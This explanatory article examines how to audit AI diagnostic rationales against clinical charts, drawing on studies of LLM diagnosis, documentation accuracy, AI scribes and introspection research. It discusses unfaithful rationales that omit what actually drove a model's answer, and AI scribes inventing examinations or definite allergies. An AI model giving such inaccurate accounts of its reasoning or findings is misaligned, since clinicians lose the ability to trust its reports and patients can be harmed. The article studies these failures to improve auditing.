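# Auditing AI diagnostic rationales with the evidence on clinicians' written reasoning

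## What is a diagnostic rationale, and why check it separately from the diagnosis?

A diagnostic rationale is a written explanation of why a patient's findings point to one disease rather than another. Doctors have long included these explanations in patients' notes. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write them too, and clinicians, hospitals and regulators judge the models partly by what they write. Either the diagnosis or the rationale can be wrong while the other is right, so each needs its own check.

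### How a diagnosis comes about

A doctor starts with findings from the patient's account, the examination and any results already on file. She then draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain them, usually in order of likelihood. She picks a question or test that should separate the conditions near the top, reorders the list when the result comes in, and repeats the process until one condition is likely enough to treat. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) call this process sequential diagnosis in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They describe recognising when the evidence is good enough to stop as part of the skill. Stopping too soon is called premature closure, and a common cause is anchoring, which means staying too close to the first diagnosis suggested.

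Most of this reasoning happens in the doctor's head. When it is written down, it belongs in the "assessment and plan", the last part of a clinical note, after the history, examination and results. In the assessment, the doctor writes what she thinks is wrong, why, and what else it might be; the plan lists the tests and treatments that follow. A colleague who takes over at midnight needs this part most, because he can't learn from the word "pneumonia" alone what the day team ruled out or which result should change his mind.

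A language model asked to diagnose a case and give its reasons writes something very like an assessment and plan, with a ranked list of diagnoses, a paragraph tying the findings to the top one, and often some suggested tests. Many recent models first generate step-by-step text called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The explanation the clinician sees is a different text. It may summarise the trace, or the model may write it afresh once the answer is fixed. Some products never show the trace. Anyone auditing a rationale has to specify which of the two texts they examined.

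Neither text records the computation. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) scores what it calls expressed clinical reasoning, meaning the quality of what a reader can see in the response, and makes no claim about the process inside the model.

### A breathless patient

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A 72-year-old woman comes to an emergency department, breathless since the morning. She has known heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid backs up into the lungs and legs. She also had her left knee replaced three weeks ago. The triage nurse, who sorts arrivals by urgency, enters "heart failure" as the reason for the visit. The woman's pulse is fast and her blood oxygen is low. Both ankles are swollen, and the left calf is more swollen than the right. A blood test shows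 a high level of BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases.

An AI system reads the record and diagnoses worsening heart failure. Its rationale lists the patient's known heart failure, new breathlessness, swollen ankles and high BNP, concludes that she has too much fluid, and recommends a diuretic to clear it. The rationale is fluent and sensible, but it leaves out her knee operation and the difference in size between her calves.

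Those two findings point towards pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. Such clots often form in a leg vein and then break loose, and leg surgery makes them more likely. An embolism also causes sudden breathlessness, a fast pulse and low oxygen, and it can raise BNP because it strains the right side of the heart. The usual treatment is an anti-clotting drug, and a delay can be fatal. A CT scan of the lung arteries would normally confirm or rule out an embolism, but nobody has ordered one.

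### Correct, plausible, grounded, faithful

Whether the AI was correct depends only on its diagnosis, not on its rationale. If the scan shows no clot and the woman improves on the diuretic, the AI was correct.

A rationale is plausible if a competent reader finds it convincing. A cardiologist who read the AI's paragraph without opening the chart would probably be convinced, since the four findings together are typical of heart failure. She would be relying on the text and her knowledge of medicine, without having learned anything about this patient.

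A rationale is grounded if the record supports its statements about the patient. Suppose the AI had added that there were crackles, the sound of fluid, at the bases of both lungs. Crackles are common in heart failure, so the sentence would make the rationale more persuasive, but nobody in the emergency department recorded listening to her chest. Jiang and colleagues count a plausible but undocumented finding as an unsupported claim, though they allow a clinically defensible inference if the text qualifies it suitably. (Their use of "groundedness" is wider and also covers general medical accuracy.) The AI's actual paragraph doesn't mention crackles, and it is fully grounded because every finding in it is in the chart. A groundedness check catches invented findings, but it will miss the paragraph's failure to account for the knee.

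Last, a rationale is faithful if it correctly reports what influenced the answer. The AI's answer may have rested on the four findings, or the nurse's two words may have changed it, so that with that line blank the same model would have put pulmonary embolism first. In the second case the rationale would be unfaithful because it doesn't mention the triage line, even though each sentence in it is true. Reading the rationale can't show which case this is. As Jiang and colleagues note, that takes an experiment in which someone alters the evidence and observes whether the output changes.

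A response can have the right diagnosis and a flawed rationale, or the reverse. In the version with the crackles, if the scan is clean, the diagnosis is right but the rationale contains a fabricated finding. If that text goes into the chart, the next doctor will read about a chest examination that never took place. Jiang and colleagues would mark such a response down, because under their scheme invalid reasoning earns no credit even when the answer is correct. In the version without the crackles, if the scan shows a clot, the diagnosis is wrong and potentially fatal, but the rationale is plausible, grounded and quite possibly faithful.

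A case close to the second situation came up in Microsoft's testing of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 retells it in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). A patient had suffered months of falls, weak legs and easy bruising, with bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered test after test and finally explained the illness as a combination of several factors. The patient had scurvy. A second system, built on the same kind of model, connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet almost without fruit, and asked for a vitamin C level, which confirmed the diagnosis. An explanation that combines several causes is hard to fault just by reading it, because at least one of the causes can usually account for each finding.

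### How good the diagnoses are

This matters because AI diagnosis is good, and on several tests better than doctors', so people may rely on it.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) reports six experiments with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, models from late 2024. One used 143 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are difficult published cases with a known answer. The correct diagnosis appeared in o1-preview's differential in 78.3% of these cases and ranked first in 52%.

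The emergency experiment is closer to ordinary work. It used the records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital. The researchers gave the unedited text of each record, at three points in the patient's stay, to o1, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians. Each could list up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from a machine. When asked to guess whether a list did, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

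| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The gap is widest at triage, when the record contains the least information. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in comments gathered by the Science Media Centre, cautioned that 76 patients at one elite academic centre make a more modest case than the headlines implied. The graders also agreed on only 54% of scores. Another result is relevant to the breathless woman, because pulmonary embolism is a standard example of a "cannot-miss" diagnosis, a dangerous one that a doctor must consider even when it is unlikely. In a separate set of teaching cases, the researchers measured the share of these diagnoses that each list included at triage. The median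 for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly better than for GPT-4, attending physicians or residents.

Microsoft's study, which appeared in *Science* in October 2026, tested the whole loop of questions and tests. Its system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of three diagnoses, another picks tests, another watches costs and another checks the panel's work for consistency. The fifth, Dr. Challenger, has the job of looking for evidence against the favourite and for signs of anchoring. (In the breathless woman's case, that would be the role to bring up the calf.)

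In the benchmark Nori and colleagues described in 2025, when the system ran on OpenAI's o3, the doctor or the AI begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only in answer to a specific request. If the published case has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper makes up one that fits, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the request was misdirected. A third model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. Physicians who regraded a sample agreed well with the Judge, with a kappa of 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

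MAI-DxO, running on GPT-5, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Most of the lead came from the model itself, since GPT-5 without MAI-DxO's panel of roles scored 78.9% on the hard cases, according to Antipov's *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026). Microsoft also tried models from several other companies. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5 gave the best results.

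The comparison somewhat favors the AI. The physicians were generalists working alone on cases that would in practice go to specialists or a team, and Antipov adds that every patient in the hard set had a disease to find, whereas many people who see a doctor have nothing serious. The Judge's scale matters more for auditing rationales, because it covers the disease, its cause, its site, and how specific and complete the answer is, but not the reasons for it. A lucky guess and a well-argued diagnosis therefore get the same score. The emergency experiment by Brodeur and colleagues has the same limit, although elsewhere in the paper they graded written reasoning with a rubric, on which o1-preview scored nearly perfectly.

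Rao and colleagues (2026) assessed the stages separately in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*) and found that performance was very uneven. They gave 29 standard cases to 21 models, from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5 and Grok 4, starting with age, sex and symptoms and then adding examination findings and laboratory results. Once they had all the information, every model named the right disease more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital group's own account of the study. At the differential stage, every model failed more than 80% of the time. The researchers supplied the next batch of information even when a model failed, so it could get the differential wrong and still finish with the right answer.

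That 80% failure rate seems to conflict with the Boston results because the grading differs. As the physician Peter Attia explains, a response counts as a failure in the 80% figure unless the whole answer is right. Under the Boston method, a list succeeds if it contains the disease the patient turns out to have. Suppose the breathless woman has heart failure and a model lists heart failure, pneumonia and asthma. That list would get full marks under the Boston method, but it would fail all-or-nothing grading if the reference answer included pulmonary embolism. The stricter grading is more informative for a doctor deciding whether to order the scan.

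Rao and colleagues also combined five skills (differential, choice of tests, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous questions) into one figure, the PrIME-LLM score. They plotted a model's accuracy in each skill on one of five spokes, joined the points and measured the area inside. Scores ran from 64% to 78%, compared with 81% to 90% for plain accuracy. The score is meant to penalise models with uneven skills, but much of the drop comes from using area. If a perfect pentagon counts as 100%, a model with accuracy *a* on every spoke scores *a*², so a model with 85% on every spoke scores 72%. A model with 50% on one spoke and about 94% on the other four has the same average accuracy and scores 71%. The breakdown by stage is therefore more useful to an auditor than the combined score.

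### One patient at a time

Suppose the woman's hospital runs a system that does as well as MAI-DxO did on the emergency cases, where it got about 64 of 325 wrong. Her doctor may know that error rate but does not know whether the system is wrong about this patient.

There is a serious argument for the doctor to defer to the system. If it is right 80% of the time and a generalist alone 47%, a generalist who overrules it on a hunch will probably lose more than she gains. But those figures are averages over case histories that somebody had already written up, and this doctor has a patient in front of her whose calf she can look at. She can also check the rationale against the chart in the minute or two available. The rationale includes the ankles and the BNP but leaves out the knee operation recorded in the chart. That omission gives her a specific reason to order the scan, which she would not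 have had from the diagnosis and an accuracy figure alone.

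## How much of a clinician's work and thinking reaches the chart?

Checking an AI's rationale against a patient's chart makes sense only if the chart is a good account of what happened to the patient. Charts are partly such an account, but doctors also write notes to remind themselves, hand patients over, get paid and defend themselves in court, and each purpose changes what they include and leave out.

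### What a note is for

A doctor writing for her own memory can be brief, because a few words will remind her of the case. Writing may also help her think. For *Clinical documentation* (2012), Mamykina, Vawdrey and colleagues observed hospital residents (doctors in specialist training), some of whom wrote their daily notes before the team's ward round and said this helped them pull each case together. A colleague taking over the case needs more than a few words, but a doctor short of time will write down the diagnosis, the plan and any warning signs first, and may never record her reasons.

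US billing rules have given doctors a financial reason to record long lists of questions asked and body parts examined. In 1995 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, tied doctors' payments to what they documented, as Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) recount in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*. The agency later announced changes to these requirements for outpatient visits, starting in 2021.

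A chart can also become evidence in a lawsuit, which encourages doctors to record the dangerous conditions they considered and to word doubtful conclusions cautiously. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection. If the breathless woman's chart contained "low suspicion for pulmonary embolism", a reader couldn't tell whether the phrase was her doctor's honest estimate, a precaution against a lawsuit, or both.

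### Entries that observers could not confirm

Berdahl and colleagues compared emergency residents' notes with what the residents did. Between 2016 and 2018, trained observers at two teaching hospitals followed them from patient to patient, ticked off each step of the physical examination on a checklist and recorded the conversations. The researchers told the residents the study was about how they spent their time, so they would write their notes as usual. When the researchers revealed the real purpose, three of the twelve residents withdrew, leaving nine residents with 20 encounters each, 180 in total.

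The comparison covered two parts of the note. In the review of systems, the doctor lists the symptoms she asked about, grouped by body system, such as heart, lungs or skin. In the physical examination, she lists what she found by looking, touching and listening. The median note had 14 systems in the symptom review, while the recordings supported five. Across all notes, the recordings confirmed 755 of the 1,961 systems listed there (38.5%). For the physical examination, observers confirmed 760 of 1,429 systems (53.2%), counting only entries that implied a visible action. "Lungs clear to auscultation" counted because it takes a stethoscope, but "respirations unlabored" did not.

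In 97 of 177 notes, the resident had written the stock sentence that all other systems were negative, and the researchers treated this as a claim to have asked about all 14 systems. When they ignored the sentence, the confirmed share rose from 38.5% to 54.2%. They were more lenient when a symptom could belong to several systems, assigning it in whichever way raised the number of systems discussed and lowered the number documented.

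The results undermine the assumption that a documented examination took place, but an unconfirmed entry doesn't prove that the resident made it up. She may have gone back to the bedside without the observer. Ten of the twelve observers were undergraduates, who could miss a quick look that a physician would have noticed. The supervising doctor also signed the note and could edit it, so some entries may describe his examination. A finding may also be correct even if nobody checked, since most people's ears are normal. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because all nine residents came from one training programme.

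Firmer evidence of false entries comes from a study in which researchers secretly recorded 36 physicians seeing actors who played patients with set stories. Across 105 visits, they counted 455 findings missing from the notes and 181 falsely documented ones (summarised in Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*).

In the emergency study, documented examinations went unconfirmed much less often when they were relevant to the patient's complaint. The table shows how many of the documented examinations observers did not confirm.

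| Patient's complaint | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal or genitourinary examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or breathlessness | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or genitourinary | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

Some of these counts are small, and nobody had validated this kind of comparison before. Still, an auditor reading the breathless woman's chart would have more reason to trust an entry about her lungs than one about her ears.

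### How residents assemble a note

Software makes it easy to fill a note with text that nobody wrote for that patient that day. Mamykina and colleagues watched 11 residents at a New York hospital write 96 notes in 2010. On average, the residents switched activities more than ten times per note, looked elsewhere in the electronic record nearly four times, and looked at their paper notes once. They typed in about two separate bouts per note and pasted or auto-filled text almost as often. The researchers concluded that writing a note consists mostly of gathering and combining information, although the software treated it as uninterrupted composition.

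Some residents said they auto-filled much of the data into the note just to have it handy while they wrote the assessment. This makes it harder to infer reasoning from a chart. A potassium level may be in the note because it changed the doctor's mind, or because she auto-filled all the morning's results.

### What doctors leave out

Notes also omit a lot. In one study covered by the systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, outpatient records contained a median of 60% of the actions that observers had seen. The records were correctly blank for a median of 90% of the actions that had not taken place, so in those clinics omission was a bigger problem than recording things that had not happened.

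Clinicians seem to leave social and emotional topics out of the chart more often than medical problems. *Electronic Health Record Documentation Patterns of Recorded Primary Care Visits* (Prater, Sanchez and colleagues, 2019) compared recordings of ten visits by patients with several chronic illnesses to the notes that followed. The clinicians documented 66 of the 73 chronic conditions discussed and 16 of the 19 new problems, but only 11 of the 36 social and emotional topics (30.6%), even though they had spent more time per visit on those topics than on new problems. The sample is small, but the gap is wide, and the omitted information could affect a diagnosis. One patient expected to lose her health insurance and prescription coverage. If the breathless woman had stopped taking a diuretic because she couldn't afford it, that would be a good reason to expect her heart failure to worsen, and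 it might well be missing from her chart.

Whether a subject reached the notes also depended on who raised it. Weiner and colleagues filmed 49 primary care visits in the US Department of Veterans Affairs. When the clinician raised psychosocial issues, 92% of notes covered them, compared with 45% when the patient did. Only 31% of notes fully covered the medical issues that patients raised. Nearly half of the notes also contained information that reviewers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't.

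Spoken reasoning seems to be especially easy to lose. On a surgical ward round, a senior surgeon usually makes most of the decisions while the most junior doctor writes the notes. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 bedside discussions on these rounds at two Australian hospitals. They called a point "major" if leaving it out of the notes would probably harm the patient's progress or delay discharge. The junior doctors omitted 28.3% of the major points and recorded 4.1% incorrectly. In one case, the team discussed removing a urinary catheter, but the junior doctor wrote that it would stay in.

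The omission rate for "minor" points was 40.6%. The researchers' example of a minor point was the reasoning someone voiced before a decision, as opposed to the decision itself. The category also includes other remarks, so the 40.6% doesn't measure lost reasoning alone. But a panel that included surgeons and junior doctors had agreed on these definitions, so clinicians themselves think a chart can mostly do without the reasons.

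### Missing differentials and missed diagnoses

In *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013) found 190 diagnostic errors, and in 81.1% of them the clinician had documented no differential diagnosis at the first visit. At two large US health systems, they used a computer search to flag primary care visits that were followed within 14 days by an unplanned hospital admission or another visit. Physicians then reviewed the flagged records and a random sample of unflagged ones. They counted an error if the information available at the first visit should have led the clinician to the right diagnosis or to further tests. They could see how each case had turned out, which can bias this kind of review. The 81.1% figure covers only visits with errors, so it can't by itself show whether doctors who don't write down alternatives miss more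 diagnoses.

The 81.1% figure has no comparison group. The researchers also read 614 unflagged records to look for errors, but they report how often the differential was missing only for cases where they found one. If primary care doctors omit the differential in 80% of all visits, 81.1% is ordinary. Even a much lower rate of omission among correct diagnoses wouldn't show that the missing list caused the errors. A doctor who thinks of only one disease has no alternatives to write down, so the omission may result from narrow thinking. If a rule required her to list three conditions, she might do so without thinking any more about the diagnosis. Another doctor may consider three conditions and write down only one.

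In about four-fifths of these cases, the note did not show what else the clinician had considered, so an auditor could not have used it to grade an AI's differential against the clinician's.

Singh and colleagues also found that the clinician had pasted earlier progress notes into the new one in 14 visits, or 7.4% of the error cases. The reviewers judged that copying mistakes contributed to the error in about a third of those visits.

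### Notes drafted by AI scribes

Many clinicians now use an AI scribe to draft their notes. The software records and transcribes the conversation with the patient, and a language model turns the transcript into a note for the clinician to edit and sign. Working from the whole conversation should reduce omissions. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. The AI drafts scored higher than clinicians' own notes for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5 against 3.94) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). In a larger comparison of eleven products, human notes scored higher on every measure, so it isn't clear that scribes write better notes than people.

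Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite that comparison in *One note in three*. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes for errors against the transcripts. One AI model proposed possible errors, two models from different companies tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. At least one proposed error survived this review in 31.3% of the notes.

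That percentage depends heavily on how strict the checking is. When the researchers gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of proposed errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Human checks didn't establish how strict the standard should be. A physician upheld 20 of 21 errors that had passed the strict check and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12, but they also accepted all 13 of the rejected errors that the researchers had mixed in. Either the strict standard threw out real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible mistake.

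The kinds of error are more informative than the error rate. Two of the products added physical examinations to notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash. The third product often omitted the working diagnosis. In one case, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice that followed but not the diagnosis.

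Other notes were too definite. They recorded an ECG as performed in the clinic that day when the patient still had to arrange it, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the draft recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

Physicians have found similar problems in their own patients' notes. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe in the summer of 2024 and checked 356 of its drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18% of the drafts omitted something the physician would have included, and 11.5% contained invented information. In 5.3%, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. Fox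 and colleagues found omissions in a similar share of notes, 15.4%, although they counted very differently.

The clinician who signs the note is the safeguard against errors in the draft. In the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes unedited. Light editing could mean that the draft was good or that the physician barely read it, and the share of words changed doesn't show which.

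It is also unclear whose reasoning such a note contains. The scribe has only the conversation, so it misses anything the doctor thought but didn't say. What she said was meant for the patient, and may be simpler or more reassuring than what she would write for a colleague. The model then selects what belongs in the record, and the review *For the record* points out that this takes clinical judgement. A sentence in the assessment may therefore be the doctor's explanation, the model's reconstruction of it, or a guess by the model that she read and didn't change. A few of the 279 physicians surveyed in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) complained that some drafts lacked appropriate clinical reasoning.

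### When "possible" becomes definite

Doctors' edits to AI drafts give some idea of how they think the drafts misstate certainty. Zhou and colleagues compared 62,811 draft sections with the versions that clinicians signed, looking for hedges such as "may" and "likely". In the passages that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections gained a hedge where there had been none, and 3,135 lost all their hedges. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". The tendency to add hedges is modest, because about 90% of sections had no hedging edit of this kind and the word list included "or" and "if", which often express no doubt. Clinicians may have been correcting drafts that overstated the evidence, or protecting themselves legally, a motive described in interviews with clinicians.

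In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether language models preserve a doctor's doubts. In 1,200 passages and reports from hospital records, they marked 9,184 words or phrases that set the certainty of a clinical statement, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia". They used five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and something to check for. Three models then rewrote each text twice, once as a handover summary for another clinician and once in plain language for the patient.

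With ordinary instructions, the models left out between 45% and 67% of the targets. They preserved the original level of certainty in only 34% to 46% of the targets they kept, and in another 38% to 45% they removed the hedge and stated the target as definite. They made statements more doubtful in about 2% of cases or fewer. Explicit instructions to keep the hedges helped, but the models still turned 24% to 40% of the retained targets into definite statements.

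These figures are less precise than they look. About a third of the markings were negations, such as "no pneumonia", so the totals mix lost hedges with lost negatives. A rule-based program did the marking, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. The models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) were small or inexpensive models from 2025, and stronger models may do better. But the errors were overwhelmingly in one direction. When the researchers asked Gemini directly, it also identified the right level 78.4% of the time, which suggests that much of the loss comes from rewriting, and less from misunderstanding the hedge.

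Suppose the day team had written "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded" in the breathless woman's chart. If a handover summary dropped the phrase, the night doctor would lose the reason to order a scan. If the summary listed only "pulmonary embolism", he might treat a clot that nobody had found.

### Checking a rationale against the chart

When an AI's rationale contradicts the chart, someone should find out why, because the chart is often right. Laboratory results usually reach the record straight from the analyser, and observers in the emergency study confirmed most of the examinations relevant to the patient's complaint. Agreement with the chart is much weaker evidence about whether the rationale is true. Suppose a template had entered "calves normal" for the breathless woman before anyone examined her legs. An AI that cited her normal calves as a reason against a clot would pass a groundedness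 check even though its reason was false. If an AI scribe had written the entry, the check would only compare one model's text with another's.

An auditor who uses the doctor's written reasoning as the answer key may penalise an AI for suggesting a condition that the doctor considered but didn't write down.

Training a model on charts builds the same weakness into its rationales. The model learns to predict what clinicians write, and they often write after they have decided, with colleagues, payers and lawyers in mind. From thousands of notes about breathless patients with heart failure, it could learn that swollen ankles and a high BNP belong in the assessment, whether or not those findings influenced the doctors who listed them. None of the studies described here tested this, but it follows from the kind of text the model is trained on. Its rationale could read exactly like a good clinical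 note and still reveal little about how the model or any doctor reached the diagnosis. Fuller notes would only partly help, because doctors have limited knowledge of what influenced their decisions.

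## Do clinicians know which findings drove their decisions?

Doctors can usually say why they ordered a scan. Psychologists have argued for half a century about where such answers come from. A doctor may be remembering what led her to order the scan, or she may be inferring a sensible reason, much as a colleague could.

### Reasons that people infer

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people mostly infer the reasons for their judgements. On their account, someone asked to explain a judgement applies a general theory about what causes judgements of that kind, and the explanation is right when the theory happens to fit the case.

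In their best-known demonstration, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

They also describe an experiment with a comparison group. Women read a long file on a job applicant in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what influence such details would have. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects and the outsiders' guesses 0.98. For ratings of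 how much they liked her, the readers' reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report counts as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. (Critics later objected to the statistical tests in this experiment, and a reanalysis found signs that the readers did have some self-knowledge.)

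A doctor can accurately report what drove a decision without having insight into how they made it. Nisbett and Wilson noted that clinical psychologists could report with some accuracy how they had weighed test scores, but suggested that the psychologists were reciting rules learned in training.

The main reply is that the experiments don't support so broad a claim. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review of earlier research selective and argued that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to want. A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), distinguishes a decision process from its causes. On this view, a shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position had influenced the comparison. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help an auditor much,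 because the auditor wants to know about such influences. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies couldn't show that people are never right.

The best evidence against Nisbett and Wilson comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then to say how much weight they had given each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the weights implied by their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues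 also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The choosers were more accurate than the observers, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and so passed the test Nisbett and Wilson had set.

So people can sometimes report what influenced their choices. But these participants were expressing their own tastes, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. A doctor has learned which findings ought to matter, and she may report those instead of the ones that drove her decision.

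### How judgement analysis works

To check a doctor's stated reasons, researchers need a separate estimate of what influenced her. In judgement analysis, they estimate this from her decisions on many cases that differ in known ways. Each piece of information that may influence her, such as the patient's age or a test result, is called a cue.

The researchers first write cases in which the cues vary independently. Among real patients, heart failure, swollen ankles and a high BNP tend to occur together, so nobody could tell which of the three a doctor was responding to. In the invented cases, some patients have swollen ankles and a normal BNP, and others have a high BNP without swollen ankles. The doctor then rates every case on a scale, for example by giving the likelihood, from 0 to 100, that she would order a CT scan of the lung arteries.

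Next, the researchers fit a regression to that one doctor's ratings:

Ŷ = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ

Here Ŷ is the model's predicted rating for a case, and X₁ to Xₖ are the values of the *k* cues in that case. Each weight, b₁ to bₖ, is the change in the predicted rating when its cue rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The constant b₀ is the prediction when every cue is zero. A computer finds the values of b that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual ratings.

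Suppose X₁ is 1 if the patient has had recent surgery and 0 if not, and X₂ is 1 if one calf is more swollen than the other and 0 if not. If a doctor's fitted equation is Ŷ = 10 + 5X₁ + 40X₂, she typically gives a rating of 10 to a patient with neither finding, 15 to one with only recent surgery, 50 to one with only unequal swelling, and 55 to one with both. She might sincerely name both findings as her reasons, but unequal swelling raises her rating eight times as much as surgery does.

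Cues come in different units, so researchers usually convert each weight to a standardised one:

βᵢ = bᵢ × sᵢ / s_Y

Here, sᵢ is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of cue *i* across the cases, and s_Y is the standard deviation of the doctor's ratings. A weight of 0 means her ratings did not change with the cue. If the cues are independent, β² is the share of the variation in her ratings associated with that cue, so a weight of 0.4 corresponds to 16%.

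Finally, the doctor says how much each cue influenced her, and the researchers compare her stated weights with the fitted ones.

The equation describes how her ratings depend on the cues. Harries (1995) calls such a model "paramorphic" in the doctoral thesis *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, meaning that it has the same general shape as the doctor's policy, though her thinking may work quite differently and need not involve any such arithmetic.

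### Thirty-five doctors and 130 imaginary patients

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, applied the method to 35 general practitioners (GPs) in and around Plymouth, England. The GPs judged whether to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug, a decision that depends on a patient's overall risk of heart disease. They all saw the same 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 cues, including cholesterol level, diabetes, smoking and family history. The researchers generated the cue values at random so that no two cues correlated above 0.20. For each patient, the GP clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely they were to prescribe.

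Immediately afterwards, a researcher went through the list of cues with each doctor. The doctor said which end of each cue's range would make her more likely to prescribe, or that the cue made no difference, and rated how much it influenced her decisions from 0 to 10. The researchers interviewed 34 doctors and had usable ratings of the cases from 33. The table compares what the doctors said about six of the cues with what they did.

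| Cue | Said it made them likelier to prescribe (of 34) | Significant positive weight (of 33) | Mean fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 | 0.38 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 | 0.09 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Patient keen on treatment | 27 | 16 | 0.17 |

The doctors were right about cholesterol's influence on their decisions. 31 of 34 said family history made them more likely to prescribe, but it had a statistically significant positive weight for only 7 of 33. They gave family history and diabetes the same median rating, 7 out of 10, although diabetes had more than twice the average effect on their decisions. The patient's wishes had a larger average effect than any medical risk factor except cholesterol, yet the doctors rated those wishes no higher than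 high blood pressure.

Summing the published counts for all 13 cues shows that the average doctor claimed to have used about ten, while about four had a significant weight in the regressions. Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew which risk factors were relevant but found it too hard to combine so many in their heads.

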